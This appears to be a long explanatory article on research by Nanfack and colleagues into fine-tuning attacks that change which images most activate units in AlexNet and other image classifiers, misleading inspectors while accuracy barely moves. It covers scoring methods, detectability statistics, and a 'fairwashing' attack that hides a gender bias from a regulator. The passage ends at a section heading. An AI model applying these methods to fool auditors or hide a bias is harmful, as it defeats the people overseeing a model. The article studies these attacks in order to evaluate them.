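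A natural check is to compare the channel's original ranking, or its original top images, with those of every other channel in the altered network. A close match isn't enough to show that the role has moved, though, because many layers contain similar channels to begin with. The 2023 preprint by Nanfack and colleagues therefore divides the best match after the attack by the best match that already existed before it:

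$$\text{Kendall-}\tau\text{-W}_j = \frac{\max_{i \neq j} \tau(R_j, R'_i)}{\max_{i \neq j} \tau(R_j, R_i)} \qquad \text{CLIP-W}_j = \frac{\max_{i \neq j} S(T_j, T'_i)}{\max_{i \neq j} S(T_j, T_i)}$$

$R_j$ is the original ranking of the images by channel $j$, and $R'_i$ is the ranking by channel $i$ after the attack. Suppose the highest CLIP similarity of any other channel to channel $j$'s original role was 0.72 before the attack and is 0.70 afterwards. CLIP-W is then 0.97, so no other channel is now closer to that role than the closest one was before. Nanfack and colleagues treat values below or close to 1 as a rough sign that the whack-a-mole effect is absent. A value clearly above 1 means some other channel has moved closer to the original role.

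The published values of Kendall-τ-W do not fit this formula. Fine-tuning without an attack leaves the channels almost unchanged, so the ratio should be near 1. For CLIP-W it is 0.999, but the reported average for Kendall-τ-W is 0.058. Some values for attacked channels are even negative, which requires one of the two best matches to be a negative correlation. The figures may come from another version of the score, such as the difference between the two maxima, which would be near zero for an unchanged layer. But a threshold of 1 would be useless for a difference, since even a rise in the best match from 0.4 to a perfect 1 would give only 0.6. Until this is resolved, CLIP-W is the safer score.

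### Swapped, redundant and scattered roles

The easiest case to construct is a swap, in which two channels trade places and each one's original ranking reappears exactly in the other. If the best match before the swap was 0.4, Kendall-τ-W as defined above would be 1/0.4 = 2.5, which is a clear warning sign.

CLIP-W changes much less. In the invented example, the channel's old top images had a similarity of 0.80 to each other and 0.72 to the nearest other channel's images. After a complete swap, the partner has exactly the old images, so CLIP-W is 0.80/0.72 = 1.11. If the nearest channel's similarity had started at 0.79, a complete swap would give 1.01, which anyone using the rule would read as no transfer.

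The scores are weakest for channels that were redundant from the start. Suppose two channels both respond to domes, and the attack changes only one of them. CLIP-W correctly stays at 1, because no other channel has become more similar to the old role, but an inspector can still find a dome detector in the unchanged channel. The ratio therefore can't show whether the role is still visible somewhere in the layer. It also ignores which channel is nearest. For channel 193 of Conv5, the nearest match was channel 90 before the attack and channel 163 after it, with a CLIP-W of 0.991. Nanfack and colleagues take this as evidence against whack-a-mole, since channel 163 is no closer than channel 90 was. But channel 163 may still have taken over a role that had belonged to channels 193 and 90.

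In the follow-up on circuits, Nanfack and colleagues acknowledge that channels can swap visualizations during fine-tuning, and they use another ratio for synthetic images. It compares a channel's new image with its own old image and with the closest old image from anywhere in the layer. This comes closer to measuring whether the channel has taken over another channel's role.

Averages can also hide changes in individual channels. If five of Conv5's 256 channels had a CLIP-W of 1.3 and the rest had 0.95, the average would be 0.957. Nanfack and colleagues guarded against this by plotting every channel's best match before and after the attack. They still caution that their whack-a-mole scores "may be imperfect", because validating them would require someone to inspect all the channels and check which ones correspond.

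Even a perfect search for the nearest channel would miss a role that fine-tuning had spread across many channels. Suppose the old activation of a dome channel equals the sum of the new activations of 16 other channels, which vary independently and by equal amounts. Each of the 16 has a Pearson correlation of only 0.25 with the old channel, which corresponds to a τ of about 0.16 if the activations are normally distributed.

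Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) met a similar difficulty in *Convergent Learning* when they trained four networks based on AlexNet from different random starting weights and looked for matching units. Some units had nearly perfect counterparts in another network, but for others the best correlation was only around 0.3. One possible reason is that two networks can cover the same features with different numbers of units. If one uses six filters for human faces and the other uses five, one-to-one matching leaves one filter without a partner. A nearest-unit search, like the one in the W scores, avoids this problem by letting several units share a partner, but it still compares each unit with only one candidate at a time.

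They therefore also predicted each unit from units in the other network, using a regression that keeps only a few predictors. The same method could test whether an attack has spread a channel's role across several channels, by predicting each original channel from several altered ones at once. If the prediction succeeded, the layer would still contain the information that the original channel carried, even though someone inspecting the top-activating images one channel at a time might never find it.

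## What the attacks changed in ImageNet classifiers

Nanfack and colleagues ran most of their experiments on the pretrained AlexNet from the PyTorch software library. They ranked the ImageNet training images for every channel of a layer before and after two passes of fine-tuning. The push-down targets were the ten original top images, and the push-up decoys were 100 images of goldfish. Before fine-tuning, AlexNet classified about 56.5% of the validation images correctly.

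In the baseline without an attack, two more passes of training with only the maintain loss hardly changed the top images. The channels of Conv5 had an average τ of 0.969 and an average CLIP-δ of 0.001, and accuracy stayed at 56.5%.

This baseline is easy to exceed because the maintain loss is already at its minimum when fine-tuning begins, so it hardly changes the weights. Retraining AlexNet for an ordinary purpose, such as recognising new objects, changes the weights much more and may unintentionally replace many top images. The baseline shows that the attack loss caused the changes described below, but not that they are larger than the changes from ordinary retraining.

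### One channel at a time

The 2023 preprint by Nanfack and colleagues reports a τ of −0.030 and a CLIP-δ of 0.144 for the single-channel push-down attack, which replaced the whole list of top-activating images and lowered accuracy by 0.04 points. A τ this close to zero means that the new ranking is almost uncorrelated with the old one. About 51% of the image pairs swapped order, roughly what shuffling the images would produce.

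AlexNet can do without the channel, so such a thorough reordering barely lowers accuracy, but it's less clear what the channel does afterwards. If it had become almost inactive on most images, τ would also be near zero, because many images would have tied activations. The new top images can't rule this out, since even an almost inactive channel has a top five.

Nanfack and colleagues repeated the attack on other channels of Conv5, one at a time. For most channels, the new top-activating images clearly showed different things from the old ones. The exceptions were channels 4 and 6, which had relatively low CLIP-δ scores.

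### All the channels of Conv5 at once

When Nanfack and colleagues attacked all 256 channels of Conv5 together, the average τ fell to 0.530 and the average CLIP-δ rose to 0.249. Accuracy ended at 56.2%, about 0.3 points below the start. The average τ means that 23.5% of the pairs swapped, compared with 1.6% in the baseline. This is less than half the share swapped in the single-channel attack, which would make sense if the later layers still depend on most of the information that Conv5 carries.

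The average hides large differences between channels. These are the ImageNet labels of the five highest-ranked training images for three of them:

| Channel | Before the attack | After the attack | τ | CLIP-δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | mosque, cocktail shaker, stupa, teapot, mosque | binoculars, tripod, soap dispenser, beer bottle, mortarboard | 0.575 | 0.238 |
| 170 | four peacocks, bell pepper | green mamba, green snake, police van, tree frog, green mamba | 0.639 | 0.181 |
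| 9 | Yorkshire terrier, file, Norfolk terrier, Norwich terrier, chiffonier | barrel, rain barrel, space heater, rain barrel, saltshaker | 0.072 | 0.447 |

Channel 9 changed the most. Its old list mixed small terriers with furniture (in ImageNet, a "file" is a filing cabinet and a "chiffonier" is a chest of drawers). The new list is mostly barrels and has no dogs. About 46% of the image pairs swapped order, so the channel's new ranking is nearly unrelated to the old one. An inspector who saw only the new list would have no reason to associate the channel with terriers.

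In channel 170, the attack removed the peacocks from the top-activating images, and the new list is mostly green animals. The old list had a bell pepper in fifth place and a tree frog in sixth, so the channel may have responded to green all along, with the more striking peacocks making this harder to notice. If so, the attack removed one interpretation of the channel and left another that was also partly true. An inspector would change their description from "peacocks" to something like "green, smooth animals", which doesn't explain the police van.

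Channel 2 is harder to judge. No label appears on both lists, and the domes are gone, but a soap dispenser and a beer bottle are upright, rounded objects that narrow towards the top, like a cocktail shaker. In their follow-up on circuits, Nanfack and colleagues describe this channel in the original network as roughly a detector of circular objects with a vertical axis. Two or three of the five new images would still fit that description, but the binoculars and the mortarboard (a square graduation cap) would not.

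These cases cast doubt on some of what Nanfack and colleagues conclude from the labels. Because the old and new labels hardly overlap, they infer that an inspector would probably arrive at a different concept. But they also see significant overlap in content between the old and new images of channels 2 and 170. Labels name objects, and a channel may respond to a shape or a colour that many objects share, so its labels can change completely when its meaning has changed only partly. The researchers judged the images themselves and used CLIP as a second check. They did not ask participants to describe the units or predict their responses, so it remains uncertain how many channels would mislead people.

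The preprint also reports ten randomly chosen Conv5 channels, none of which kept any of its original top five images in its new top five. The push-down loss directly lowers the activations on those images, so this only confirms that the optimisation worked. The replacement images matter more, and they vary as much across these ten channels as across the three in the table. Channels 102 and 132 had high CLIP-δ scores, and their old and new top images had no classes in common. Channels 227 and 254 had low scores, and some of their new top images were different photographs of the same classes.

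### Goldfish at the top

The push-up attack is more ambitious because it specifies what the inspector should see in every channel. On Conv5, it produced an average CLIP-δ of 0.150 and an average τ of 0.654, with a classification accuracy of 56.3%.

The attack put goldfish among the top five images of most channels sampled. Nanfack and colleagues drew ten channels at random and found at least one goldfish in the new top five for all but channels 15 and 23. Goldfish made up most of the top five in six channels, and all of it in channel 125. Goldfish are about 0.1% of the training set, so five images picked at random would include one only about 0.5% of the time. A second random sample of ten channels, drawn for a different purpose, had at least one goldfish in every top five. If the two samples don't overlap, the attack placed a goldfish in the top five of 18 out of 20 channels.

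An inspector could dismiss one goldfish among five images as an oddity, but the effect on channel 43 was stronger. Its six highest-ranked images were originally a daisy, an ear of corn and four photographs of dogs, and afterwards they were five goldfish and a wig. Its τ was 0.740, so only 13% of the pairs had swapped order. Nanfack and colleagues conclude that the channel still behaves much as it did, but that its top images have become useless for finding out how it behaves.

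The average CLIP-δ is lower for the push-up attack (0.150) than for the push-down attack (0.249), even though the push-up attack filled many channels' lists of top-activating images with fish. One reason is that some lists changed only partly. Another is that the score can be low even when the change is obvious, as when channel 170 switched from peacocks to goldfish.

The attack also moved many more images than necessary. Moving 100 photographs to the top of a ranking of 1.28 million changes the order of at most about 0.016% of the pairs, which would leave τ at 0.9997. An average τ of 0.654 means that about 17% of the pairs swapped, roughly a thousand times as many. Images with patches similar to the decoys' rise with them. Nanfack and colleagues saw this in the lists, where images that share traits with goldfish also moved up. The attack therefore changes the channel's response to a large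 part of the dataset, not just to the few images in the inspector's list.

### Photographs left out of the fine-tuning

An inspector could avoid an attack that only worked on the images used for fine-tuning by ranking other photographs. Nanfack and colleagues therefore also ranked the ImageNet validation images, and they report in the published paper that these show the same change in content as the training images.

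The preprint's appendix supports a weaker claim for the push-down attack. It shows the top five training and validation images for ten randomly chosen channels of Conv5. In every channel, at least one of the original top five validation images had dropped out, and in most, a different image ranked first. All five were replaced in only some channels, such as 37 and 50, where τ was low and CLIP-δ was high.

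The criterion of losing at least one image out of five is easy to meet, because four of the old images can remain and a tiny change can swap the fifth and sixth if their activations are nearly equal. The same count for the baseline network would show how often such swaps happen without an attack. Still, near-ties can't easily explain the complete replacements in channels 37 and 50, and Nanfack and colleagues report that the general trends in the training and validation images were similar.

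The comparison is also a stricter test of the attack than it may seem. The top five of 50,000 validation images are the top 0.01%, which in the training set is about 128 images, and the attack targeted only ten of those. The validation lists therefore include images comparable to training images ranked well below the targeted ones. This difference in rank may explain some of the gap between the training and validation results, and the rest may be because fine-tuning affected the target photographs more than similar ones.

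The push-up attack generalised better. In all ten channels of the second sample, the new top five validation images included at least one goldfish, and the number of goldfish was similar to that in the training lists. The decoys were 100 particular training photographs, so the network must have come to respond more strongly to goldfish in general rather than just memorising those photographs. As Nanfack and colleagues point out, though, the validation images come from the same distribution as the training images. We can't tell from these results what an inspector would see with medical scans, drawings or photographs from another source.

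### Early and late layers

Nanfack and colleagues ran the push-down attack on each of AlexNet's five convolutional layers in turn. The table gives averages over all channels in each layer, with the share of swapped pairs calculated from τ.

| Layer | CLIP-δ | τ | Swapped pairs | CLIP-W | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conv5, no attack | 0.001 | 0.969 | 1.6% | 0.999 | 56.5% |
| Conv5 | 0.249 | 0.530 | 23.5% | 0.963 | 56.2% |
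| Conv4 | 0.205 | 0.548 | 22.6% | 0.974 | 56.2% |
| Conv3 | 0.127 | 0.573 | 21.4% | 0.963 | 56.1% |
| Conv2 | 0.056 | 0.612 | 19.4% | 0.994 | 56.3% |
| Conv1 | 0.043 | 0.682 | 15.9% | 0.996 | 56.1% |

The attack changes less in earlier layers by both scores. The published results give one average per layer without a spread, so small differences between neighbouring layers, such as the τ values of Conv4 and Conv5, may not mean much. The overall trend is steady, however, and matches the training curves, where the attack loss fell quickly and almost without interruption for Conv4 and Conv5 but not for the earlier layers.

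Nanfack and colleagues suggest two explanations. The first is that an early layer has few or no adjustable weights before it. A filter in the first layer of PyTorch's AlexNet covers 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, so it has 363 weights. Apart from a bias, only these weights affect how its channel ranks images, and after any fine-tuning the channel will still detect some small pattern of colour and contrast. A channel in Conv5 depends on its own weights and those of four earlier layers, about 1.9 million in all, so fine-tuning can change what it responds to in many more ways.

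A follow-up by Nanfack and colleagues suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. In ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers, they attacked an early layer that has only two convolutions before it. They used a different attack, ProxPulse, which raises a unit's response to two chosen pictures and to slight variations of them. It lowered the average τ to −0.377, so 69% of the pairs swapped, and reduced accuracy from 80.3% to 79.6%. Two convolutions were therefore enough to reorder the images more thoroughly than the push-down attack did in any layer of AlexNet. The comparison is imperfect because ProxPulse also used a learning rate ten times as high and lowered accuracy more.

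The second explanation is that early filters have to pass on most of the information in the picture. If fine-tuning changes them too much, later layers can't recover what was lost. The accuracy figures fit this idea. The rule for adjusting $\alpha$ kept the loss of accuracy within similar limits for every layer, so the table shows roughly how much change each layer allowed for a similar loss. Conv1 allowed the least change, and attacking it lowered accuracy as much as attacking any other layer. Repeating the attack on Conv1 with a looser limit would test the explanation more directly. The comparison with Conv2 needs some caution. Its attack started with a smaller $\alpha$ and ended with the smallest loss of accuracy, so a stronger attack may have been possible within the limit.

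CLIP-δ probably exaggerates the effect of depth. From Conv5 to Conv1, it falls by more than four fifths, while the share of swapped pairs falls by only about a third. In early layers, the score can stay low even when all the top images change. Similarly, ResNet-50 has a CLIP-δ of only 0.126 despite the extensive reordering. But the score doesn't account for the whole trend, because τ, which doesn't depend on CLIP, also changes less in the early layers. Nanfack and colleagues also saw only minor changes when they looked at the images for Conv1 and Conv2.

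### Whether other channels took over the old roles

Nanfack and colleagues conclude that the whack-a-mole problem was minimal, meaning that few roles had moved to other channels. The average CLIP-W was below 1 in every layer, so the closest match for a channel's old top images was, on average, slightly less similar after the attack than before. In a plot of all 256 Conv5 channels, the closest match is also usually slightly less similar after the attack, and where it is more similar, the difference is small.

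Channel 2 is typical. The nearest match for its old top images is channel 187 by CLIP-W, with a value of 0.971, and channel 47 by rank correlation. Neither channel's top images look much like the old ones.

Nanfack and colleagues chose to discuss channel 193 as a hard case. Its nearest match was channel 90 before the attack and channel 163 after it, and its old top images visibly resemble channel 163's new ones. The researchers say they picked a channel whose best match had become closer, but the reported CLIP-W of 0.991 means that it had become slightly less close. Either way, an inspector who went through all the channels would still find one that seems to do what channel 193 used to do, so for this channel the attack changed where the role appears in the layer without hiding it.

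CLIP-W is also a coarse test. The push-down attack replaced most of the top images in the layer, yet the average CLIP-W fell only from 0.999 to 0.963. The score uses the best match among 255 other channels, so one of them will often have top images fairly similar to the old ones by chance. The results make it unlikely that the channels exchanged roles wholesale, but they are much weaker evidence against partial transfers or transfers in a handful of channels.

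The results for the early layers were less clear. The other score, Kendall-τ-W, rose on average from 0.048 in Conv5 to 0.302 in Conv1. Nanfack and colleagues attribute this to channels that were already redundant, because CLIP-W stayed close to 1. This explanation is plausible for filters that detect edges and colours, but the published values of Kendall-τ-W don't match its definition, so the rise is hard to interpret.

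### Networks other than AlexNet

Nanfack and colleagues repeated the push-down attack on a block in one of the late layers of EfficientNet, a more modern and more accurate convolutional network than AlexNet. This tests whether the attack depends on some peculiarity of AlexNet, which is old and small. On average, the effect was slightly stronger than in Conv5 of AlexNet, with a τ of 0.503 and a CLIP-δ of 0.262. None of the original top five images remained in the randomly chosen channels that they show. CLIP-W was 0.971, so there was again no sign that channels had generally exchanged roles. The attacked network had an accuracy of 77.5%, but the results table gives no figure for EfficientNet before the attack, so it doesn't show how much the attack reduced accuracy.

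Nanfack and colleagues report similar findings for ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32, a vision transformer. In AlexNet, all the information the classifier uses about an image has to pass through Conv5. ResNet-50 and vision transformers have skip connections, which carry information around a layer and add it back in afterwards. An attack on a whole layer that has a skip connection around it can therefore disturb that layer more before later layers lack the information they need, so success there would be less surprising than success on Conv5.

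There is little evidence on transformers. The 2026 follow-up by Nanfack and colleagues covers only convolutional networks (AlexNet, ResNet-50, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-201). *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (2024) describes another fine-tuning attack, but it targets synthetic feature visualizations and does not show how easily someone could change the top-activating images of a transformer's units.

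## Why accuracy barely moves and what it fails to test

The push-down attack replaced the top images of most Conv5 channels in AlexNet but lowered accuracy by only about 0.3 points. The researchers designed the maintain loss and the rule for $\alpha$ to keep this drop small, so the question is how the top images could change so much without a larger drop in accuracy.

### Why the constraint leaves so much room

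The small number of targeted images explains only a small part of why accuracy barely moves. The push-down loss targets ten images for each of 256 channels, which is at most 2,560 images, or 0.2% of the training set. Misclassifying all of them would lower training accuracy by at most 0.2 points, and the validation set contains none of them. But the attack also changed the channels' responses to other images. About 23.5% of all image pairs swapped order, so the network must still classify many images correctly even though their Conv5 activations have changed.

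It can do so partly because the later layers can adapt. Fine-tuning updates the whole network, and about 58.6 million of AlexNet's 61 million weights are in the three layers after Conv5. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) describes an experiment that shows how well these layers can adjust to a different input. The researchers took an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes and froze all its layers up to the pooling step after Conv5. They then applied a random rotation, which replaces each channel with a weighted mixture of all the channels, and retrained the last three layers from new starting weights. The network reached 51.7% accuracy, compared with 51.9% after the same retraining without the rotation.

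In that experiment, the later layers learned from scratch, whereas the attack makes small adjustments to trained weights. Nanfack and colleagues suspect that their attack mostly changes the weights of the attacked layer, which would mean that the later layers adapt less. Repeating the attack with the later layers frozen would show how much the network's accuracy depends on their adapting.

Redundancy between channels may also help keep accuracy stable. Masking channel 0 of Conv5 lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points. Removing all 256 channels would lower it by about 56.4 points, an average of 0.22 per channel. The masking result therefore shows that this channel contributes little, but it doesn't necessarily show that other channels duplicate what it does.

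Attacking the whole layer reduced accuracy only slightly more than masking that one channel did. Conv5 must therefore still carry most of the information the classifier needs, but arranged differently across its channels.

### An exact example with two units

An invented example shows how the arrangement can change while the information stays the same. Suppose that a layer has two units and that the next layer reads them linearly, meaning that it multiplies their values by weights and adds the results. Call the units' values $h$ and the next layer's weights $w$. We can rotate both by 45 degrees:

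$$h' = Rh, \qquad w' = Rw, \qquad R = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Since $R^\top R$ is the identity matrix, the two rotations cancel out:

$$w'^\top h' = w^\top R^\top R\, h = w^\top h$$

The table shows the effect on three images when the next layer's original weights are 3 and 1. The rotated weights are 2.83 and −1.41.

| Image | Units 1 and 2 before | Units 1 and 2 after | Output before | Output after |
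|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 0 | 7.07, −7.07 | 30 | 30 |
| B | 8, 8 | 11.31, 0 | 32 | 32 |
| C | 0, 11 | 7.78, 7.78 | 11 | 11 |

Unit 1's top image changes from A to B, while unit 2's top image is still C. A is no longer the top image of either unit, so the units have not simply swapped roles. Ranking the images by squared values gives the same top images.

The outputs are the same for these three images and for every other image, so accuracy and the network's confidence in each answer don't change. No test of the outputs alone could detect the rotation, however many images it used.

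*Network Dissection* (2017) applied a random rotation to the 256 Conv5 channels of an AlexNet trained on scenes, then reversed it before the rest of the network used the output. The network's classifications didn't change. But when a program compared each channel with a fixed list of concepts, the number of distinct concepts that at least one channel detected fell by 80%.

### Why ReLU blocks the exact rotation

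Someone who can change only AlexNet's weights can't use this exact trick, because after each convolution AlexNet applies a *ReLU* (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative values with zero. In the example, image A gives unit 2 a value of −7.07 after the rotation. ReLU would change this to 0, and the output for A would be 20 instead of 30.

Rotating the values after ReLU would avoid the problem, but Conv5 weights cannot produce that rotation because some rotated values can be negative, and ReLU never outputs negative values. The *Network Dissection* experiment needed an extra step to reverse the rotation, and AlexNet has no such step.

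With ReLU, a model's creator can still rescale or swap channels without changing the outputs, but neither change gives the layer any new lists of top-activating images. There are exceptions. For example, a channel that the next layer doesn't use could respond to anything without affecting the output. In general, though, an attack that gives a whole AlexNet layer new top images has to change the outputs slightly.

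Some networks have points where the activations do not go straight into a ReLU or similar function. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) reports experiments that rotated the activations at such points in a modified ResNet-50 and in ConvNeXt, another convolutional network. Unlike in AlexNet's Conv5, rotation did not reduce the number of units that matched a recognisable concept, and in ConvNeXt it increased the number. If the next step is linear, a creator could rotate the activations without affecting the outputs, and the inspector might find the new top images as coherent as the old ones.

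### Whether an inspector could notice the drop

When accuracy drops from 56.5% to 56.2%, the model classifies 150 fewer of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images correctly. Whether an inspector could notice the drop depends on what they can compare the new accuracy with.

Suppose the inspector tests the altered network on $n$ new photographs, drawn at random from the same source as the validation images. If the network's true accuracy is $p$, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

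$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.565 \times 0.435}{50{,}000}} \approx 0.0022$$

The standard error is 0.22 percentage points, so the 0.3-point drop is about 1.4 standard errors. Even if the inspector knew that the original network's true accuracy was 56.5%, an unaltered network would score at least 0.3 points lower by chance about 9% of the time.

If someone had measured the original network on a different sample of 50,000 images, sampling error in both figures would give their difference a standard error of 0.31 points, about as large as the drop. To detect the drop 80% of the time at the 5% significance level, the inspector would need about 430,000 images for each network.

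Testing both networks on the same images is much more sensitive, because the images that both classify correctly or both misclassify cancel out. The drop is $b - c$ images, where $b$ is the number that only the original network classifies correctly and $c$ is the number that only the altered network classifies correctly. Its standard error is about $\sqrt{b+c}$ if the two networks are equally accurate.

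Suppose $b$ is 650 and $c$ is 500. The drop is 150 images with a standard error of 34, so it is 4.4 standard errors and very unlikely to be due to chance. A drop of 150 images would remain significant at the 5% level unless $b + c$ exceeded about 5,900, or nearly 12% of the validation set. The single-channel attack would be harder to detect because its drop of 0.04 points is only 20 images, which would not be significant if $b + c$ exceeded about 100.

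This comparison requires the original network, which the inspector in Nanfack and colleagues' scenario doesn't have. A published accuracy figure can partly replace the original network if that network is well known and the inspector uses the same validation images. But a creator who releases a new network can publish the altered network's accuracy, so the inspector would find no drop.

Even a statistically clear difference in accuracy wouldn't show that someone had tampered with the network, because harmless retraining changes accuracy too. In the scene classifier experiment, retraining the last three layers without any rotation raised accuracy from 50.3% to 51.9%, more than five times the drop in the Conv5 attack. Accuracy can also rise after an attack, as it did slightly, from 56.45% to 56.56%, when Nanfack and colleagues fine-tuned AlexNet to hide a gender bias.

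### What equal accuracy leaves untested

Two networks can have the same accuracy but classify different images correctly. With accuracies of 56.5% and 56.2%, they could in principle both be right on as few as 12.7% of the images. The attacked networks probably differ from the original much less than that, because the maintain loss compares their outputs image by image. But the main results table reports only accuracy, so it doesn't show how many predictions changed.

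Accuracy also doesn't measure confidence. If the original network gives an image of a teapot a 90% chance of being a teapot, and the altered network gives it 40% with no other class above 30%, both answers count as correct. The maintain loss would reflect this difference. Nanfack and colleagues found that the loss ended very close to its starting value, which is better evidence than accuracy that the outputs stayed the same. But the loss is an average, so large changes on a small share of the images could have little effect on it.

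The maintain loss uses ImageNet training images and the accuracy figures come from similar photographs, so neither measures how the altered network would classify very different pictures. An inspector could test those too, but the network in the rotation example would pass every such test because its outputs match the original network's for any input.

### Recent evidence that similar outputs allow different insides

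Several papers from 2025 and 2026 examine how much a network's behaviour constrains what happens inside it. They help show whether the attacks exploit something unusual about AlexNet, although none of them measured top-activating images or involved attempts to deceive an inspector.

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared small networks that each draw a single picture by taking a pixel's coordinates and returning its colour. An evolutionary search produced one network that drew a skull, and the researchers used ordinary gradient-based training to make another network draw the same skull. They then displayed each inner neuron's response as a picture and found that the two networks built the skull in very different ways. The skull picture shows a network's output for every possible input, so no untested input could have revealed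 a difference in behaviour, though this was shown only for toy networks.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied two-layer linear networks, which are simple enough to analyse mathematically. They found that two such networks can compute the same function with different internal representations, or compute different functions with similar representations. They also found that networks that still work well when random noise disturbs their weights have much less freedom in how they represent their inputs. But this restriction may not keep individual units' top images from changing. Noise of equal strength in every direction has the same effect after a rotation, so a rotated linear network is as robust as the original, even though its units have different top images.

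The maintain loss rewards a small Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two networks' outputs. However, in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved that two networks can have an arbitrarily small divergence while their last-layer representations remain far from any linear transformation of each other. In a simulated pair, they reduced the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, and the correlation between the representations stayed near zero.

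They also trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and found two with almost identical test losses, 1.19 and 1.18, but clearly different arrangements of the classes. Trucks lay between cars and ships in one classifier and between cars and horses in the other. But the divergence between the two classifiers was about 1.1, so their outputs were not close. The pair shows that classifiers can perform similarly with different internal representations, but it doesn't demonstrate the theorem's stronger claim in trained networks. In separate experiments with artificial data, wider networks learned more similar representations, so large networks may differ less in practice than the theorem allows.

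A small divergence can hide large internal differences because it gives little weight to unlikely classes. Suppose a network lowers the probability of one class from one in a million to one in a billion. This adds only about 0.000007 to the divergence, but it changes the class's *logit*, the raw score from which the network computes the probability, by 6.9 relative to the other classes. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, showed that if both networks give every class a probability of at least $\tau$, then

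$$d_{\text{logit}}^2 \le \frac{4(\log \tau)^2}{\tau}\, d_{\text{KL}}$$

where $d_{\text{logit}}^2$ is the average squared distance between the two networks' logits and $d_{\text{KL}}$ is the average divergence. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, $\tau$ can't exceed 0.001, so the factor in front of the divergence is at least 190,000. A divergence of 0.01 would guarantee only that the squared distance is below about 1,900, which is practically no guarantee.

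The same paper tested this with distillation, the kind of training done with the maintain loss. The researchers trained "teacher" networks on artificial bird pictures to recognise 33 classes and 33 attributes, such as the colour of the crest. They trained "student" networks to match only the teachers' class outputs, then checked whether a simple linear classifier could read the attributes from the last layer.

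| Network | Class accuracy | Attribute accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 91% | 92% |
| Student trained to match probabilities (KL divergence) | 93% | 6% |
| Student trained to match logits | 92% | 75% |

Guessing would give an attribute accuracy of about 3%. The students that matched probabilities classified the birds slightly better than their teachers did, but lost almost all the attribute information that a linear classifier could read. Naming the class doesn't require the attributes, so this loss is not very surprising. But the students trained on logits kept most of that information, even though they too were trained only on the teachers' class outputs. The difference between the two groups of students comes from the unlikely classes.

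Both papers by Nielsen and colleagues concern the last layer before the class scores, and it is an open question how far their theory extends to earlier layers such as Conv5. Their guarantees also require more classes than there are values in that last layer. AlexNet doesn't meet this condition, because it has 1,000 classes and 4,096 values. Its last-layer representation can therefore change in at least 3,096 independent directions without affecting any class score, as long as the values stay non-negative.

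The students also learned from separate random seeds, whereas an attacked network starts as an exact copy of the original. Fine-tuning AlexNet with only the maintain loss left its top images almost unchanged. A distillation loss of this kind therefore allows large internal changes but does not cause them. In the attacks, the attack loss pushes the network towards different top images.

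## Hiding a bias from someone who inspects top images

Suppose a regulator finds several units in an image classifier whose top-activating images show almost only men. The regulator can see this without any labels, and it might prompt questions about how the network treats women. A push-down attack could remove those images from the top, but it doesn't control what replaces them, and the new images might show men too. Nanfack and colleagues therefore designed a third attack, in which the network's creator uses a set of photographs with gender labels, which the regulator doesn't have, to make the top-activating images look more balanced. The network's classifications stay as accurate and as biased as before.

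### Fairwashing with other explanations

Nanfack and colleagues call this attack *fairwashing*. *Fair Enough?* (2023), a critical review of fairness requirements for algorithms, credits the word to *Fairwashing* (2019), in which Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues define it as "promoting the false perception that a machine learning model respects some ethical values".

In their version, a company leaves its unfair model alone and shows an auditor a substitute, a short list of if-then rules that makes nearly the same decisions. A program searches for rule lists with a low value of

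$$(1-\beta)\cdot\text{error} + \beta\cdot\text{unfairness} + \lambda K$$

Error is the share of decisions on which the rules and the model differ, unfairness is the gap between two groups' rates of positive decisions, and $K$ is the number of rules. The weights $\beta$ and $\lambda$ set how much unfairness and the number of rules count. The company can then pick whichever list of rules suits it.

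*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) attacked two popular methods that explain a single decision by altering the input and seeing how the output changes. The altered inputs often look unlike real data, so a program can learn to recognise them. Slack and colleagues built a system that decides by race alone for real people but uses a harmless rule when it detects an altered input. They report that the explanations no longer showed race as important. Nanfack and colleagues also cite Anders and colleagues (2020), who exploited the instability of feature attributions, which score how much each part of an input contributed to a decision.

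All of this work concerned explanations of a model's decisions. The attack by Nanfack and colleagues applies the idea to the top-activating images of individual units.

### Matching two groups of photographs

The attack loss compares a unit's responses to two groups of labelled photographs. It uses *pre-activations*, the unit's values before ReLU, because ReLU would cut off part of the distribution. The attack targets AlexNet's penultimate layer, where each unit gives a single number per image. For the targeted units $j$, the loss is

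$$L_{\text{fair}} = \sum_j \left[(\mu_{0,j} - \mu_{1,j})^2 + (\rho_{0,j} - \rho_{1,j})^2\right]$$

Here $\mu_{0,j}$ and $\mu_{1,j}$ are the unit's mean pre-activations on the two groups, and $\rho_{0,j}$ and $\rho_{1,j}$ are the means of the squared pre-activations. The loss is zero when both means match across the groups, which also makes their variances equal. It replaces the push-down or push-up loss in the combined objective.

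The loss has no term for top-activating images, but a small difference between group averages can have a large effect on which images rank highest. Suppose a unit's pre-activations are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in each group, and the mean is 0.5 for men and 0 for women. With 1,800 photographs of each, about 24 of the top 30 would show men. Removing the difference in means would lower the expected number to 15.

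Nanfack and colleagues considered matching only the highest activations of the two groups, which is closer to what the creator wants. They report that this failed on photographs not used in the fine-tuning because it concerns only the tail of the distribution, but they give no figures. It plausibly failed because the network can change its response to a few photographs without changing its response to similar ones, whereas the averages depend on thousands of photographs. This can't be the whole explanation, since the push-up attack generalised from only 100 photographs of goldfish. Photographs of men in various roles have much less in common than photographs of goldfish, which may make it harder to generalise from a few of them.

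### Measuring how balanced the units are

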